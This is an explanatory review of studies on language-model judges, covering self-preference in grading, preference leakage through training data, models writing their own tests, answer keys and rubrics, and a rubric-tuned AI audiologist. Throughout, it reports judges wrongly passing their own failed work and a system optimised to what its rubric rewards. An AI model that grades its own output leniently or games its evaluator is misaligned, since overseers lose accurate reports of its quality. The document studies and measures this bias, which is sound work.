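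Tasks with checkable answers avoid the problem of deciding which answer is better. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) used mathematics problems, multiple-choice questions and coding tasks. Eleven judges compared their own answers with those of seven other models. The researchers called self-preference legitimate when the judge's own answer was right and the other was wrong, and harmful when the reverse was true.

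Much of the self-preference was legitimate. When Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer to a mathematics problem that only one of the two models had solved, it was right 96.6% of the time. Models that did better at a task tended to judge answers to it more accurately, with correlations between .71 and .90. But when Qwen2.5-72B was wrong and the other model was right, it still chose its own answer 86% of the time in mathematics and 73% of the time on the multiple-choice questions. Stronger models made fewer mistakes, but when they were wrong, they were more likely to prefer their own answer.

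### A better baseline

Even the 86% figure may not show favouritism, because models are often bad judges of the questions they get wrong. Suppose a model wrongly believes that an opened jar of pesto keeps for a month. It will give that answer and, as a judge, prefer it to a rival's correct answer of five days. It would probably also prefer "a month" if somebody else had written it.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, built a baseline for measuring self-preference. For each question that a judge had got wrong, they found another model that had also got it wrong. They then compared how often the judge preferred its own wrong answer to a rival model's correct one with how often it preferred the other model's wrong answer to that same correct answer. If a judge chooses its own wrong answers 60% of the time and other models' wrong answers 50%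 of the time, only the 10-point difference counts as self-preference. For open-ended tasks, they replaced wrong answers with answers that reference models had rated worse than the rival's.

They applied this baseline to reproductions of four earlier experiments, including those of Panickssery, Chen and Wei, and Chen and Wang, with 37,448 comparisons in total. Only 51% of the earlier results remained statistically significant, and the baseline accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that the original methods measured. The very small Qwen2.5-0.5B chose its own worse answers 49.8% of the time and other models' worse answers at almost exactly the same rate, as a random judge would. On the news summaries from the 2024 work, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were 18 to 23 points less likely to choose their own worse summaries than other models' worse summaries.

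Some self-preference remained after the subtraction. Llama 3.3 70B had chosen its own wrong answers to multiple-choice questions 65.4% of the time, and 23.3 percentage points of that remained. The larger Qwen2.5 models also consistently preferred their own answers. The results were similar, though noisier, when the researchers used only cases where both models had given the same wrong answer, so the preference probably wasn't just due to the other model's mistakes being more obvious than the judge's own.

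This is good evidence that earlier studies overstated favouritism, but it is less reassuring about self-grading. In the pesto example, the judge has no bias by this definition, yet it still passes the chatbot's wrong answer. If the chatbot and its judge are the same model, the chatbot will be wrong about most of the things the judge is wrong about, while a rival will get some of those questions right and lose marks for it. The team's score would be too high whether the cause was favouritism or shared error. Roytburg and colleagues' baseline helps explain why a judge makes an error, but a team that wants to know how far its score is off should also look at the figure before the baseline is subtracted.

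### Self-preference on checklists

Most of these studies had judges choose between two answers. In April 2026, Pombal and colleagues published the first study of self-preference in the yes-or-no format the chatbot team uses. This format seems to leave little room for favouritism, especially when a criterion is as plain as "no commas".

Twelve models from five families produced the outputs and also judged them. The study's basic measure is the overestimation rate, which is the share of an output's failed criteria that the judge wrongly marks as met. A high rate could just mean that a judge is lenient with everyone, so the researchers compared two rates:

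self-preference ratio = overestimation rate on the judge's own outputs ÷ average overestimation rate on unrelated models' outputs

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference, and a ratio of 2 means the judge is twice as likely to overlook its own failures. The average leaves out models from the judge's own family, which have a separate ratio.

Two of the study's three benchmarks have criteria that a program can check. IFEval contains 541 prompts with instructions such as avoiding commas. LiveCodeBench contains programming problems, and the researchers asked each judge whether code would pass each of 5,685 tests. On LiveCodeBench, eight of the 12 judges had ratios clearly above 1. GPT-5's was about 20 (95% confidence interval 16.6 to 24.6). The table shows where some of these ratios come from.

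| Judge | Own failures wrongly passed | Unrelated models' failures wrongly passed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.2 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 19.9% | 3.3% | 6.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.0% | 22.3% | 1.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.8% | 57.9% | 1.3 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 59.7% | 61.5% | 0.97 |

GPT-5's ratio is so high partly because GPT-5 is an accurate judge. It got 97% of its verdicts right and wrongly passed only 1.9% of unrelated models' failures, and dividing by such a small number gives a large ratio. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrongly passed the same share of its own failures as GPT-5 did, but its ratio is only 1.7 because it also wrongly passed many of other models' failures. The ratio can also hide bias in a lenient judge. On IFEval, the smallest Gemma model passed 96% of unrelated models' failures, so its ratio could not have exceeded 1.04 even if it had passed all of its own.

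Subtracting the two rates makes GPT-5 stand out less. It is still the most biased judge, but the 36-point gap between its rates is less than twice the next largest, Llama 4 Maverick's 20 points. Because GPT-5 failed only 337 tests, the 128 failures it wrongly passed would add just over two percentage points to its own pass rate. Its false passes for the average unrelated model would add less than half a point.

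Another possible explanation is that better programmers make subtler mistakes, which any judge would find harder to catch. Pombal and colleagues tested this by looking only at tests that both GPT-5 and another strong model had failed. GPT-5 was still 5.5 times as likely to overlook its own failure as Claude Sonnet 4.5's, and 12.3 times as likely to overlook its own as Qwen 3 235B's. This comparison resembles Roytburg and colleagues' baseline, and a lot of self-preference remains. But each ratio is based on fewer than 250 tests, and the 5.5 could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 13.

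The evidence from IFEval is weaker. Eleven of the 12 judges had ratios above 1, but only two were clearly above 1. GPT-5's ratio was 1.47, but the interval was wide, from 0.48 to 2.53, because GPT-5 had broken only 32 instructions. It wrongly passed itself on seven of them, so a few different verdicts would have removed the effect.

### Self-preference on medical questions

The third benchmark was OpenAI's HealthBench, whose criteria came from physicians. OpenAI also makes two of the 12 judges, GPT-5 and gpt-oss-120B. No judge wrote the rubric, however, so the study mostly isolates the effect of the grader.

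HealthBench has no answer key, so Pombal and colleagues used the majority vote of five large judges, one from each family, as the reference. GPT-5 again had the highest ratio, at 1.54. Five judges had ratios below 1, meaning they graded their own answers more harshly than those of unrelated models: Llama 4 Maverick (0.71), Llama 4 Scout (0.80), Claude Haiku 4.5 (0.90), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.93) and the smallest Qwen model (0.96). The interval for Sonnet included 1. The reference probably hides some bias, because every judge's family had a vote in it. Leaving out the judge's own family raised GPT-5's ratio to 1.67 and gpt-oss-120B's from 1.00 to 1.26.

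The researchers also measured how much each judge raised or lowered its own score, after adjusting for its overall leniency. The smallest Gemma model gave itself almost 11 points too many out of 100, which is the source of the paper's headline figure of up to 10 points. GPT-5 gave itself 4.6 points too many, and the other ten judges raised or lowered their own scores by less than 3 points.

The small Gemma model came tenth of the 12 by the reference vote, but would have come about fifth with itself as the judge. Few people would choose such a small model to judge a medical benchmark, so GPT-5's case is more realistic. Its extra 4.6 points did not affect its rank, since it was already 8 points ahead, but a bonus of that size could easily change the order further down, where only 3.4 points separated the third-placed model from the sixth.

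This bias might affect the chatbot team less than a company comparing its model with competitors. Both versions of the team's chatbot run on the same model, so if the judge favored everything that model writes equally, the effect would cancel out. It would not cancel out if the new system prompt made the answers sound more like the judge's usual writing, or produced more of the kinds of content that the judge grades leniently when the content is its own.

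On HealthBench, self-preference was stronger for questions about communication, emergency referrals and global health, and slightly stronger for criteria that describe something bad, such as giving inaccurate information. The estimate for communication is very uncertain, but it is still a warning for the chatbot team, whose criteria are mostly about how the chatbot communicates.

### Telling the judge who wrote an answer

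In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (August 2026), Chae, Kim and colleagues tested whether judges treat an answer differently depending on what they are told about its author. They used ten recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model repeatedly chose 20 story ingredients from a list of 200 ready-made sentences, and then all ten judged the resulting sets on four seven-point scales. Because the models didn't write the sentences, no judge could favour its own prose style.

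Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own sets higher average marks. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's sets highly. The average gap fell to 0.003 points after the researchers adjusted for the quality of each model's sets and the severity of each judge, and dropped two judges that gave almost everything the same marks. With those two judges included, it was 0.18, although the average effect was not significant in a statistical model that let the bias differ from judge to judge. The bias in that model varied considerably between judges, so an average near zero does not mean that every judge was neutral.

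The researchers then paired sets that a judge had rated almost equally. They told the judge that a set was "your own selection" or came from "another language model", and half of these labels were false. Sets with the "own" label scored 0.43 points higher on average, while the true source made almost no difference. All ten judges gave higher marks to sets labelled as their own. Six both raised their marks for "own" sets and lowered them for "other" sets, while Claude Opus 4.7 mainly raised its marks for "own" sets and GPT-5.5 mainly lowered its marks for "other" sets.

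In a second experiment, the judges rated research proposals on ten-point scales. The "own" label raised the overall score by about 0.2 points and raised scores for novelty and excitement, but it lowered scores for feasibility. This effect is easy to avoid in ordinary grading, where nobody needs to tell the judge who wrote what. It is harder to avoid when a model drafts an answer and then scores it in the same conversation, because the model can see from the conversation that it wrote the answer.

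### Possible causes

The label experiment shows that a judge's marks can change when an answer is labelled as its own. It is harder to establish whether judges recognise their own unlabelled answers and favour them for that reason. Pombal and colleagues asked nine judges to guess which outputs were their own. On LiveCodeBench, the self-preference ratio was 1.88 for outputs that judges correctly identified as their own and 0.72 for those they failed to identify. The gap was smaller on HealthBench (1.01 and 0.78) and smaller still on IFEval.

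This fits the correlation that Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported, but causation could run the other way. A judge that rates code as correct may be more likely to guess that it wrote the code. An experiment that made a judge better at recognising its own output without changing its other abilities would be more convincing than either correlation.

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri suggested in 2024 that judges prefer familiar wording. They measured familiarity by perplexity, which is low when a model can easily predict a text, as it usually can with its own. If familiarity were the whole explanation, self-preference would disappear among equally familiar texts. Among the most familiar quarter of outputs in Pombal and colleagues' study, the self-preference ratio was still 1.48 on LiveCodeBench, but it was 1.03 on HealthBench and 0.94 on IFEval. Familiarity therefore can't explain the result for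 code, though it may explain much of the small effect elsewhere.

Wording seems to affect how much models favour their own answers. Chen, Wang and colleagues had another model rewrite both answers in the same "attractive" style before the judges compared them. Llama 3.1 8B's bias towards its own answers fell from 18.7 points to 7.2, and the 70B version's fell from 3.3 to 1.4. A humorous rewrite reduced Qwen2.5-7B's bias from 8.4 points to 5.9. The researchers found little change in meaning, but they checked with an embedding model, which represents texts as numbers and could miss a small factual error.

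Shared errors are probably the most important cause on tasks with right answers. A model that misunderstands a programming problem when writing code will probably misunderstand it again when judging, and related models may too. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B was about nine times as likely to overlook GPT-5's failures as those of unrelated models, but only six times as likely to overlook its own. Self-recognition would not predict a higher figure for GPT-5's failures. The two models may miss the same kinds of errors, or GPT-5's mistakes may be subtler. Either would also help explain why Roytburg and colleagues' baseline removed so much of the apparent bias.

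### What reduced the bias

Asking judges to reason before giving a verdict reduced self-preference in earlier experiments, but not consistently in later ones. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that reasoning step by step reduced harmful self-preference on mathematics and multiple-choice questions, and that models trained to reason at length reduced it further. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the test with their baseline and found no consistent benefit, and Qwen models often became more biased. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 reasoned more in Pombal and colleagues' IFEval experiments, its accuracy rose from 84% to 92%, but its self-preference ratio also rose, from 0.98 to about 1.6. The intervals overlap slightly, so the rise in self-preference may be partly noise, but there is no sign that reasoning reduced it.

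More structured judgments had mixed success. Yang, Hu and colleagues had judges choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and then took a majority vote. This reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average in four strongly biased models. Most of the improvement came from a 70% fall in LongCat-Flash-Chat, so the typical benefit was much smaller. Pombal and colleagues found that marking a checklist produced less self-preference than choosing between two answers, but no less than giving a single overall score.

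Panels of judges from different model families have the strongest supporting evidence. When Pombal and colleagues replaced GPT-5's verdicts on LiveCodeBench with the majority vote of a five-family panel that included GPT-5, the ratio fell from 20.2 to 4.2 for GPT-5's outputs, from 1.78 to 1.29 for Claude Sonnet 4.5's, and from 1.34 to 0.48 for Llama 4 Maverick's. The 0.48 means the panel was harder on Llama's failures than on other models'. Most of the ratios on IFEval also fell, but none of the changes was large enough to rule out chance.

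A panel can't remove errors that its members share. The researchers looked at the LiveCodeBench tests that every model had failed, so the correct verdict was always "not met". The five judges still agreed with one another more than chance would predict, so they must have been making some of the same mistakes. Dropping criteria on which judges disagree also reduced self-preference, though it may leave only easy criteria.

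A team that can use only one judge should at least avoid choosing a model related to its own. Replacing GPT-5 with gpt-oss-120B as the judge would have helped little, since gpt-oss-120B wrongly marked about 30% of GPT-5's failed tests as passes, compared with 38% when GPT-5 was the judge.

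## Experiments in which one model writes the test, the rubric or the training data and also grades

The judges in the previous section mostly graded answers to questions that someone else had written. If the chatbot team also used its model to write the test questions, the model would control both what is tested and which answers are accepted. Researchers have had grading models also write the test questions, the rubric or another model's training data, and have measured how the scores change.

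### Writing the test and grading the answers

*When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) studied translation with Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4. All three models translated every text, and the researchers varied who wrote the texts and who graded the translations. In one condition, a model wrote 200 texts per language direction, and MetricX-QE, a separate translation-scoring program, graded the translations. In another, the model graded translations of 200 texts that people had written. In the third, one model both wrote the texts and graded the translations. The main results are for translation into English from Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo, low-resource languages that models have had relatively little text to learn from.

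The researchers turned the scores for each text into ranks, with 1 the best, and averaged them. They then calculated:

bias = a model's average rank on its own benchmark − its average rank on the other two models' benchmarks

A negative number means that the model does better on its own benchmark than on its rivals'. These are the average ranks when one model had both roles:

| Translator | Gemini's benchmark | GPT-4.1's benchmark | Claude's benchmark | Bias |
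|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.222 | 1.509 | 1.457 | −0.261 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.525 | 1.222 | 1.506 | −0.294 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.564 | 1.782 | 1.123 | −0.550 |

Claude's average rank was 1.123 on its own benchmark and 1.673 on the other two, a difference of −0.550. Every model came first on its own benchmark, and Claude came last on both of the others, so anyone's choice of translator would have depended on which company's model had made the test.

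The bias figure measures how much the three benchmarks disagree, which is not quite the same as how wrong each one is. When Gemini's benchmark moves Gemini up, it also moves Claude down, which makes Claude's own bias look larger. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the other two models are only a stand-in for true quality and that human rankings would be better.

Splitting the roles gives a less tidy picture:

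| Role | Gemini | GPT-4.1 | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the test only | −0.124 | −0.239 | −0.093 |
| Grading only, on human-written texts | −0.302 | −0.443 | −0.303 |
| Both | −0.261 | −0.294 | −0.550 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that the bias from writing the test and the bias from grading it compound. All three models clearly favoured themselves more when they graded a test they had written than when they only wrote it. The evidence that a biased grader becomes more biased if it also writes the test is much less clear. Gemini and GPT-4.1 were more biased when they only graded, and only Claude's bias in both roles exceeded the sum of its two separate biases. This comparison is rough, because the grading-only results come from different texts and are reported separately for that reason, but it is a reason to doubt that compounding is a general rule.

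### Why the models did well on their own tests

The models favoured themselves partly because they chose texts they could translate. The original instructions asked for a text and a reference translation. When the researchers asked for the text alone, the average MetricX error on Gemini's Bemba texts rose from 2.73 to 8.49, which suggests that Gemini had been avoiding difficult material. But the models still favoured themselves on these harder texts, so there must be another cause.

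Xu and colleagues think it is repetitive writing. Each model's texts resembled one another, even on different topics, more than they resembled other models' texts. In the worst cases, the model got stuck repeating itself. One of Gemini's Aymara texts, about mobile phones, repeats a single word dozens of times, and Gemini's own translation replaced the repetition with a phrase about "various other activities". Xu and colleagues suggest that a model handles its own glitches better than other models do, but the direct evidence is weak. The paper's percentages imply that Gemini's translations kept the repetition in 47 of 52 stuck Aymara texts, compared with 49 for each of the other models.

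The researchers got better evidence by comparing the 50 texts from each model that were most like its other texts with the 50 that were least like them. With MetricX grading, moving from the first set to the second shrank the bias from −0.240 to −0.170 for Gemini and from −0.296 to −0.195 for GPT-4.1. Claude's went from −0.205 to 0.045, so it no longer favoured itself.

The choice of languages therefore matters. The same models write fluent, varied English, and when they wrote English texts for translation into Bemba or Aymara, no bias was larger than 0.15 in either direction. Translating into Bemba is hard, so a bias could have shown up. Chinese-to-English translation is less informative because nearly every score was close to the maximum. In a separate test with open-ended chat prompts, Gemini and Claude were close to neutral in English. GPT-4.1 had a bias of −0.205 in English and −0.218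 in Bemba, so fluency doesn't fully explain the bias. Still, a team working in English should probably expect a much smaller bias from this source than the headline figures.

### Mistakes in the answer key

A model can write a test that favors itself if it also writes the answers. *SILENCER* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) had seven models write tests of mathematics and language understanding, and compared the results with MATH and MMLU-Pro, two established tests written by people. The tests had answer keys, so grading didn't require an LLM judge.

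To allow for differences in difficulty, the researchers divided each model's accuracy by the average accuracy of a group of reference models. Suppose the reference models average 60% on both tests, and a model scores 60% on the human test and 66% on its own. Its relative scores are 1.0 and 1.1, and its self-bias is the difference, 0.1. The measured self-bias averaged 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding.

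Yuan and colleagues then looked for the cause by changing one part of the test at a time. The bias was small when a model reworded human questions and only slightly larger when the model chose the questions. It was large when the model wrote the answer key for human questions. Wrong answers in the key accounted for 67% of the combined effects in mathematics and 80% in language understanding. For example, if a model's answer is that pesto keeps for a month, that error would go into the key, and the model would then earn a mark for repeating it.

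These shares are approximate because part of the analysis used OpenAI's o3-mini instead of human annotators, and because some models had probably seen the human tests in training, which would hide some of their bias. To address the causes of bias they had identified, the researchers had models correct each other's answer keys and reword each other's questions, then pooled the tests, giving more weight to those that agreed with the pool. Average self-bias fell from 0.113 to 0.009, and the correlation with scores on human tests rose from 0.655 to 0.833.

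An outside answer key may reduce the grader's influence on scores even further. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) used 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each at three levels of reasoning effort, answered the questions and graded all the answers, using rubrics that another model had extracted from the official exam documents. Differences between answers explained 95.6% of the variation in scores, and differences between judges explained 0.2%. Lin found no sign that judges favored answers from their own model family.

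Lin then removed parts of the rubric for 12 of the questions. Dropping the detailed criteria but keeping the official answer made no measurable difference. When Lin also removed the official answer, agreement between judges fell from 0.888 to 0.628 (where 1 is perfect), and scores rose by 7.4% of full marks. The experiment was small and had no human graders. Its results also seem to conflict with the self-preference that Pombal and colleagues found even on criteria that a program could check. One possible reason is that Lin's judges could usually compare an answer with an official one. The chatbot team can get an official answer for how long pesto keeps, but not for whether an answer "acknowledges its limits".

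### Training a model on the judge's writing

A judge can also favour a model that learned from it, which Li and colleagues call preference leakage. Their main experiment used GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B as both teachers and judges. Each teacher answered the same 30,000 prompts, and the researchers trained separate student copies of two smaller models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, on each set of answers. They started from versions not yet trained to follow instructions, since that training might already have included another model's writing. Pairs of students then answered 1,305 questions from two public benchmarks, and their teachers judged which answers were better.

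For each student, the researchers calculated:

excess = (win rate from its own teacher − average win rate from both teachers) ÷ average win rate from both teachers

The preference leakage score is the average excess for the two students. If GPT-4o's student wins 60% of the time with GPT-4o as the judge and 40% with Gemini, its average win rate is 50%. Its excess is 20%, because 60% is 20% higher than 50%.

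The scores for Mistral and Qwen were 23.6% and 27.9% with GPT-4o and Gemini as the teachers, 16.4% and 21.9% with Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% and 1.7% with GPT-4o and Llama. For two evenly matched students, a score of 23.6% would mean that each won about 62% of the time when its own teacher judged and 38% when the other's did. A score near zero doesn't prove that either judge was fair. The formula measures disagreement between the two judges, so if GPT-4o and Llama were biased towards the same kind of writing, both could favour the same student and the score would still be zero.

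The effect weakened as the judge and the teacher became less closely related:

| Relationship between the judge and the writer of the training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Writer trained on the judge's outputs, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Writer trained on the judge's outputs, different prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family, same series (such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo) | 8.9% |
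| Same family, different series (such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 2.8% |

The second and third rows are the most worrying in practice. The new student was trained only on the writing of a model that had itself been trained on the judge's writing, yet almost all of the effect remained. Li and colleagues also mixed the teacher's answers with other data. The score rose steadily with the teacher's share, and no share was small enough to be safe.

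The judges did not seem to recognise their own students' answers, and did about as well as guessing, or worse, when asked to pick them out. The answers did carry traces of the teacher's style, since a small text classifier could tell which of three teachers a student had learned from 82.4% of the time. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing formatting had nearly as much effect. The judges were probably responding to familiar ways of writing without identifying their source.

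A preference for a certain style is not necessarily an error, and the main experiment had no human verdicts to check against. A smaller analysis had human verdicts for comparisons in which GPT-4 was the judge and one answer came from a model trained on GPT-4's outputs. GPT-4 wrongly chose that model's answer more often than it wrongly rejected it, by 17.8 percentage points. Adjusting GPT-4's verdicts with a separate set of examples reduced this gap to 7.3 points, but warning the judge about the bias did not help.

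The result depends heavily on how the student learns. The 23.6% came from training on the teacher's answers. Training on the teacher's preferences between pairs of answers gave 5.2%, and putting four of the teacher's answers in the prompt gave −2.7%. The last result is mildly reassuring for the chatbot team, which changed a prompt and trained nothing. But those four examples passed on only a style, whereas the team's prompt describes what the grader will look for.

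Leakage may also be less common than these experiments suggest. DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, trained two small models to coach dental hygiene students, using 1,000 to 3,800 examples written by Claude. They found no evidence that a Claude judge became more favourable as the number of examples grew. But if 1,000 examples were enough to teach a model Claude's style, the judge would favour the models at every training-set size, and this method would miss it. The study also had no dental expert grade the answers.

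### Rubrics that models write for themselves

The experiments above changed the questions, the answer key or the student. In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) changed only the rubric and kept the questions, answers and judge the same. Their benchmark has 1,147 pairs of answers, each marked with the answer people preferred. For each pair, two annotators independently wrote yes-or-no criteria from the user's request, without seeing either answer, and a senior reviewer merged their lists. The judge then chose the better answer with no rubric, with a rubric it had written itself, or with the human-written one.

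| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

All seven judges agreed with people on more pairs when they used human rubrics instead of their own. The gap was 22 to 28 percentage points, and about 27 for most judges. On safety questions, judges using their own rubrics agreed with people on only 25% to 39% of pairs, below the 50% expected by chance. With human rubrics, they agreed on about 90% or more. The models' safety rubrics often did not include refusal as a requirement for a good answer.

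In one example, which could have come from the chatbot team's own test, a user asks what the savings will be on "120000 for 30 year" without giving an interest rate. The human-written rubric requires an answer to notice the missing rate and ask for it. The model that wrote the other rubric tends to guess in such cases, and its rubric checks the arithmetic instead. As a result, the judge rejected an answer that asked for the rate and accepted one that assumed 3% and calculated a total.

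Sampling more rubrics did not improve GPT-4o mini's accuracy, which was 48.0% with four rubrics and 46.8% with 32. Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4% with just two human criteria and 58.0% with its own full rubric. The generated rubrics were long enough, but they included only about a quarter to a half of the human criteria, and 54% to 76% of their items, depending on the method, matched nothing in the human version.

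The 27-point gap is larger than most teams would see, because Zhang and colleagues selected difficult pairs. In many of them, the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident, which is why some judges did worse than chance without a rubric. The experiment also compares a judge's own rubric only with a human one, so the results can't distinguish a problem with judges using their own rubrics from a problem with model-written rubrics in general.

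*Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) made that missing comparison for preferences between images. With Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, agreement with people was 79.2% using Gemini's own rubrics, 78.3% using GPT-5's, 77.5% using those of a much smaller Qwen model, and 75.9% with no rubric. On this evidence, having a different company's model write the rubric would not fix much, because the models leave out similar things.

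Such omissions can let bad work through. In *RubricCraft*, Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol write rubrics for spreadsheet tasks and then grade with them. It passed 42.6% of the incorrect spreadsheets. The same judge passed 29.5% when it used rubrics that the researchers' system had refined by checking them against an attempted solution. The refined rubrics also drew on the changes in the correct spreadsheet, so it is hard to tell how much the attempt contributed.

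### Rubrics vary from one draft to the next

Even an impartial model will write a different rubric each time. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the code for each of 100 programming tasks and wrote three rubrics per task. GPT-5.4 used the rubrics to score proposed fixes from 0 to 1. Separately, GPT-5.4 graded the same fixes five times with one rubric.

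Scores varied about four times as much between rubrics (standard deviation 0.081) as between repeated gradings (0.020). Changing the rubric moved a fix's score by about 0.11 on average. It also changed how the fixes ranked. Agreement between rankings, where 1 means an identical order, was 0.96 for repeated gradings but about 0.74 for different rubrics. Averaged over many tasks, the rubrics separated working fixes from broken ones about equally well, so a large benchmark with a separate rubric for each task may be fairly safe, but a team with a single rubric is not.

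The chatbot team has only one rubric. If it ran its judge five times and got nearly the same score each time, it might report a small margin of error, but that margin would leave out the variation between rubric drafts, the largest source of variation that Gerek and colleagues found. This variation would become a bias if the team asked a model for several rubrics and kept the one on which the new system prompt does best.

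### From models to human teams

These researchers changed one role at a time, so they can attribute a change in scores to the test, the answer key, the training data or the rubric. None of them studied people who build a system around an idea of success and then write a rubric from the same idea. A model that fills two roles brings the same writing habits, gaps and mistakes to both, whereas the chatbot team wrote both its system prompt and its rubric from the criteria in its notes. That link is more direct, so these effect sizes are a poor guide to how much the team's score is inflated, and the inflation could easily be larger.

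The good results for human rubrics also don't show that the team's ten criteria are good. The chatbot team knew what its new prompt would produce, while the annotators for *RubricBench* had no system to promote and wrote their criteria without seeing the answers. A fairer reading is that people write good rubrics under those conditions, and that a model is a poor substitute for them.

Some of the causes probably apply to people too. Teams also ask about things they understand, and put their own mistakes into answer keys. Yuan and colleagues cite classroom research as evidence that people do better on tests they have written. To measure the effect in AI development, researchers could ask many teams to improve the same chatbot, with a random half writing their own rubrics and the rest using rubrics from outsiders. They would then score every chatbot on another rubric that no team had seen.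 This would be expensive because each team would count as only one observation, while a model can write and grade 200 translation texts in an afternoon.

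## Studies in which the scoring rubric also shaped the system

*A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists*, from September 2026, describes a chatbot that interviews people with hearing problems, requests and interprets tests, and recommends treatment. Its developers used a 21-item rubric to improve it, then had audiologists use the same rubric to compare it with human audiologists. The chatbot won on all 58 cases. The paper includes the full rubric and all of the system's rules, so anyone can check how closely they match.

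### Building the AI audiologist

The system runs on GPT-5, which the developers did not retrain. Instead they gave it a "playbook" of written rules, developed on 73 training cases from published teaching material. GPT-5-mini played the patient. Each case went through the same steps:

1. The AI audiologist held a consultation with the simulated patient.
2. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the transcript on all 21 items, explained the scores and suggested lessons.
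3. A curator program selected the best lessons and stored them as rules, each with a trigger, an action and an expected effect.
4. The AI audiologist repeated the consultation with the updated rules. Gemini scored it again and marked which rules had helped.

A rule stayed in the playbook if Gemini kept marking it as helpful. The developers froze the final 19 rules before the evaluation.

The rubric has respectable origins. Its communication items come from a published consensus statement on how doctors should talk to patients, and its history-taking items from guidance for audiologists. But several rules closely match what earns a high mark:

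| Rubric item | What earns a top mark | Rule in the playbook |
|---|---|---|
| Providing information | Regularly checking that the patient understands | After explaining results, ask "Does this make sense?" and wait |
| Responding to emotions | Naming and validating the emotion | If the patient fears a treatment, say that worry is normal before giving facts |
| Concerns and daily life | Drawing out the patient's concerns and goals | Ask what the patient hopes to get from the visit |
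| Breadth of diagnosis | Including some rarer possibilities | If certain reflexes are absent, list a problem beyond the inner ear, even if it ranks low |

The study itself points out the matches on understanding and emotions.

### What blinding fixed

Seventeen practising audiologists held typed consultations with the same simulated patients, one audiologist per case. Four audiologists then rated the transcripts, two per transcript, without being told which came from the AI. The AI averaged 4.30 on a five-point scale and the humans 2.96, a difference of 1.35 before rounding. It scored significantly higher on 20 of the 21 items.

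All four raters favoured the AI, by margins ranging from 0.64 to 2.34 points. The gap was still 1.10 points without the most favourable rater, so neither chance nor one eccentric rater can explain the result.

Blinding stopped raters from favouring a transcript because of its label, and nobody rated their own consultation. But asking "Does this make sense?" earned marks no matter who typed it. The human audiologists had never seen the rubric, while the AI had 19 rules distilled from feedback on it.

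The human audiologists had other disadvantages. The AI's rules came from 146 practice consultations with the simulator, while the humans averaged between four and five consultations each. Some of the rules deal with quirks of the simulator, such as its 30-turn limit and its release of one test report at a time. Having to type may also have lowered the humans' scores. The largest gap, 1.92 points, was on helping patients follow their treatment plan. A top mark there required a written summary and communication tips, for which an audiologist in a clinic might hand the patient a leaflet.

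### What the item scores suggest

In discussing circularity, the study notes that the AI's lead was spread across many items, ranging from 0.90 to 1.92 points on the 14 items with more than two possible marks. If the system had only learned a few phrases, its lead might have been confined to a few items. But Gemini gave feedback on all 21 items during development, so a successful rubric-guided process would also produce a lead across many items.

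The only item without a significant difference was the absence of made-up recommendations, where the AI scored 94% and the humans 91%. Both scores were so high that there was little room for a difference, so according to the study, this result should not be read as a sign that the system had learned more than how to satisfy the rubric.

A separate experiment tested the playbook more directly. GPT-5 conducted consultations with and without the playbook on 75 cases that the developers had not used to write it, and Gemini scored the consultations.

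| Area | GPT-5 alone | GPT-5 with the playbook |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking (out of 5) | 3.54 | 4.19 |
| Communication (out of 5) | 2.12 | 3.05 |
| Diagnosis and management (out of 5) | 3.69 | 3.88 |
| Safety items met | 84.8% | 86.3% |

The playbook mostly changed how the system asked questions and talked to patients, and did much less for diagnosis and safety. A version built on Alibaba's Qwen3.5-Plus, with its own seven rules, showed the same pattern. This experiment is more circular than the human comparison, because Gemini had also supplied the feedback behind the rules, and the developers had not formally checked Gemini's scores against human ratings. The experiment is also the only evidence of what the playbook added, since the human raters never scored GPT-5 without it.

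Across the 13 items with scores in both analyses, the correlation between the playbook's benefit and the AI's lead over humans is only about 0.03. If the playbook explains the AI's win, the AI should lead by the most on the items where the playbook helped most. The playbook added 1.80 points on exploring patients' concerns, but only 0.24 on helping patients follow their plan, where the AI's lead was largest.

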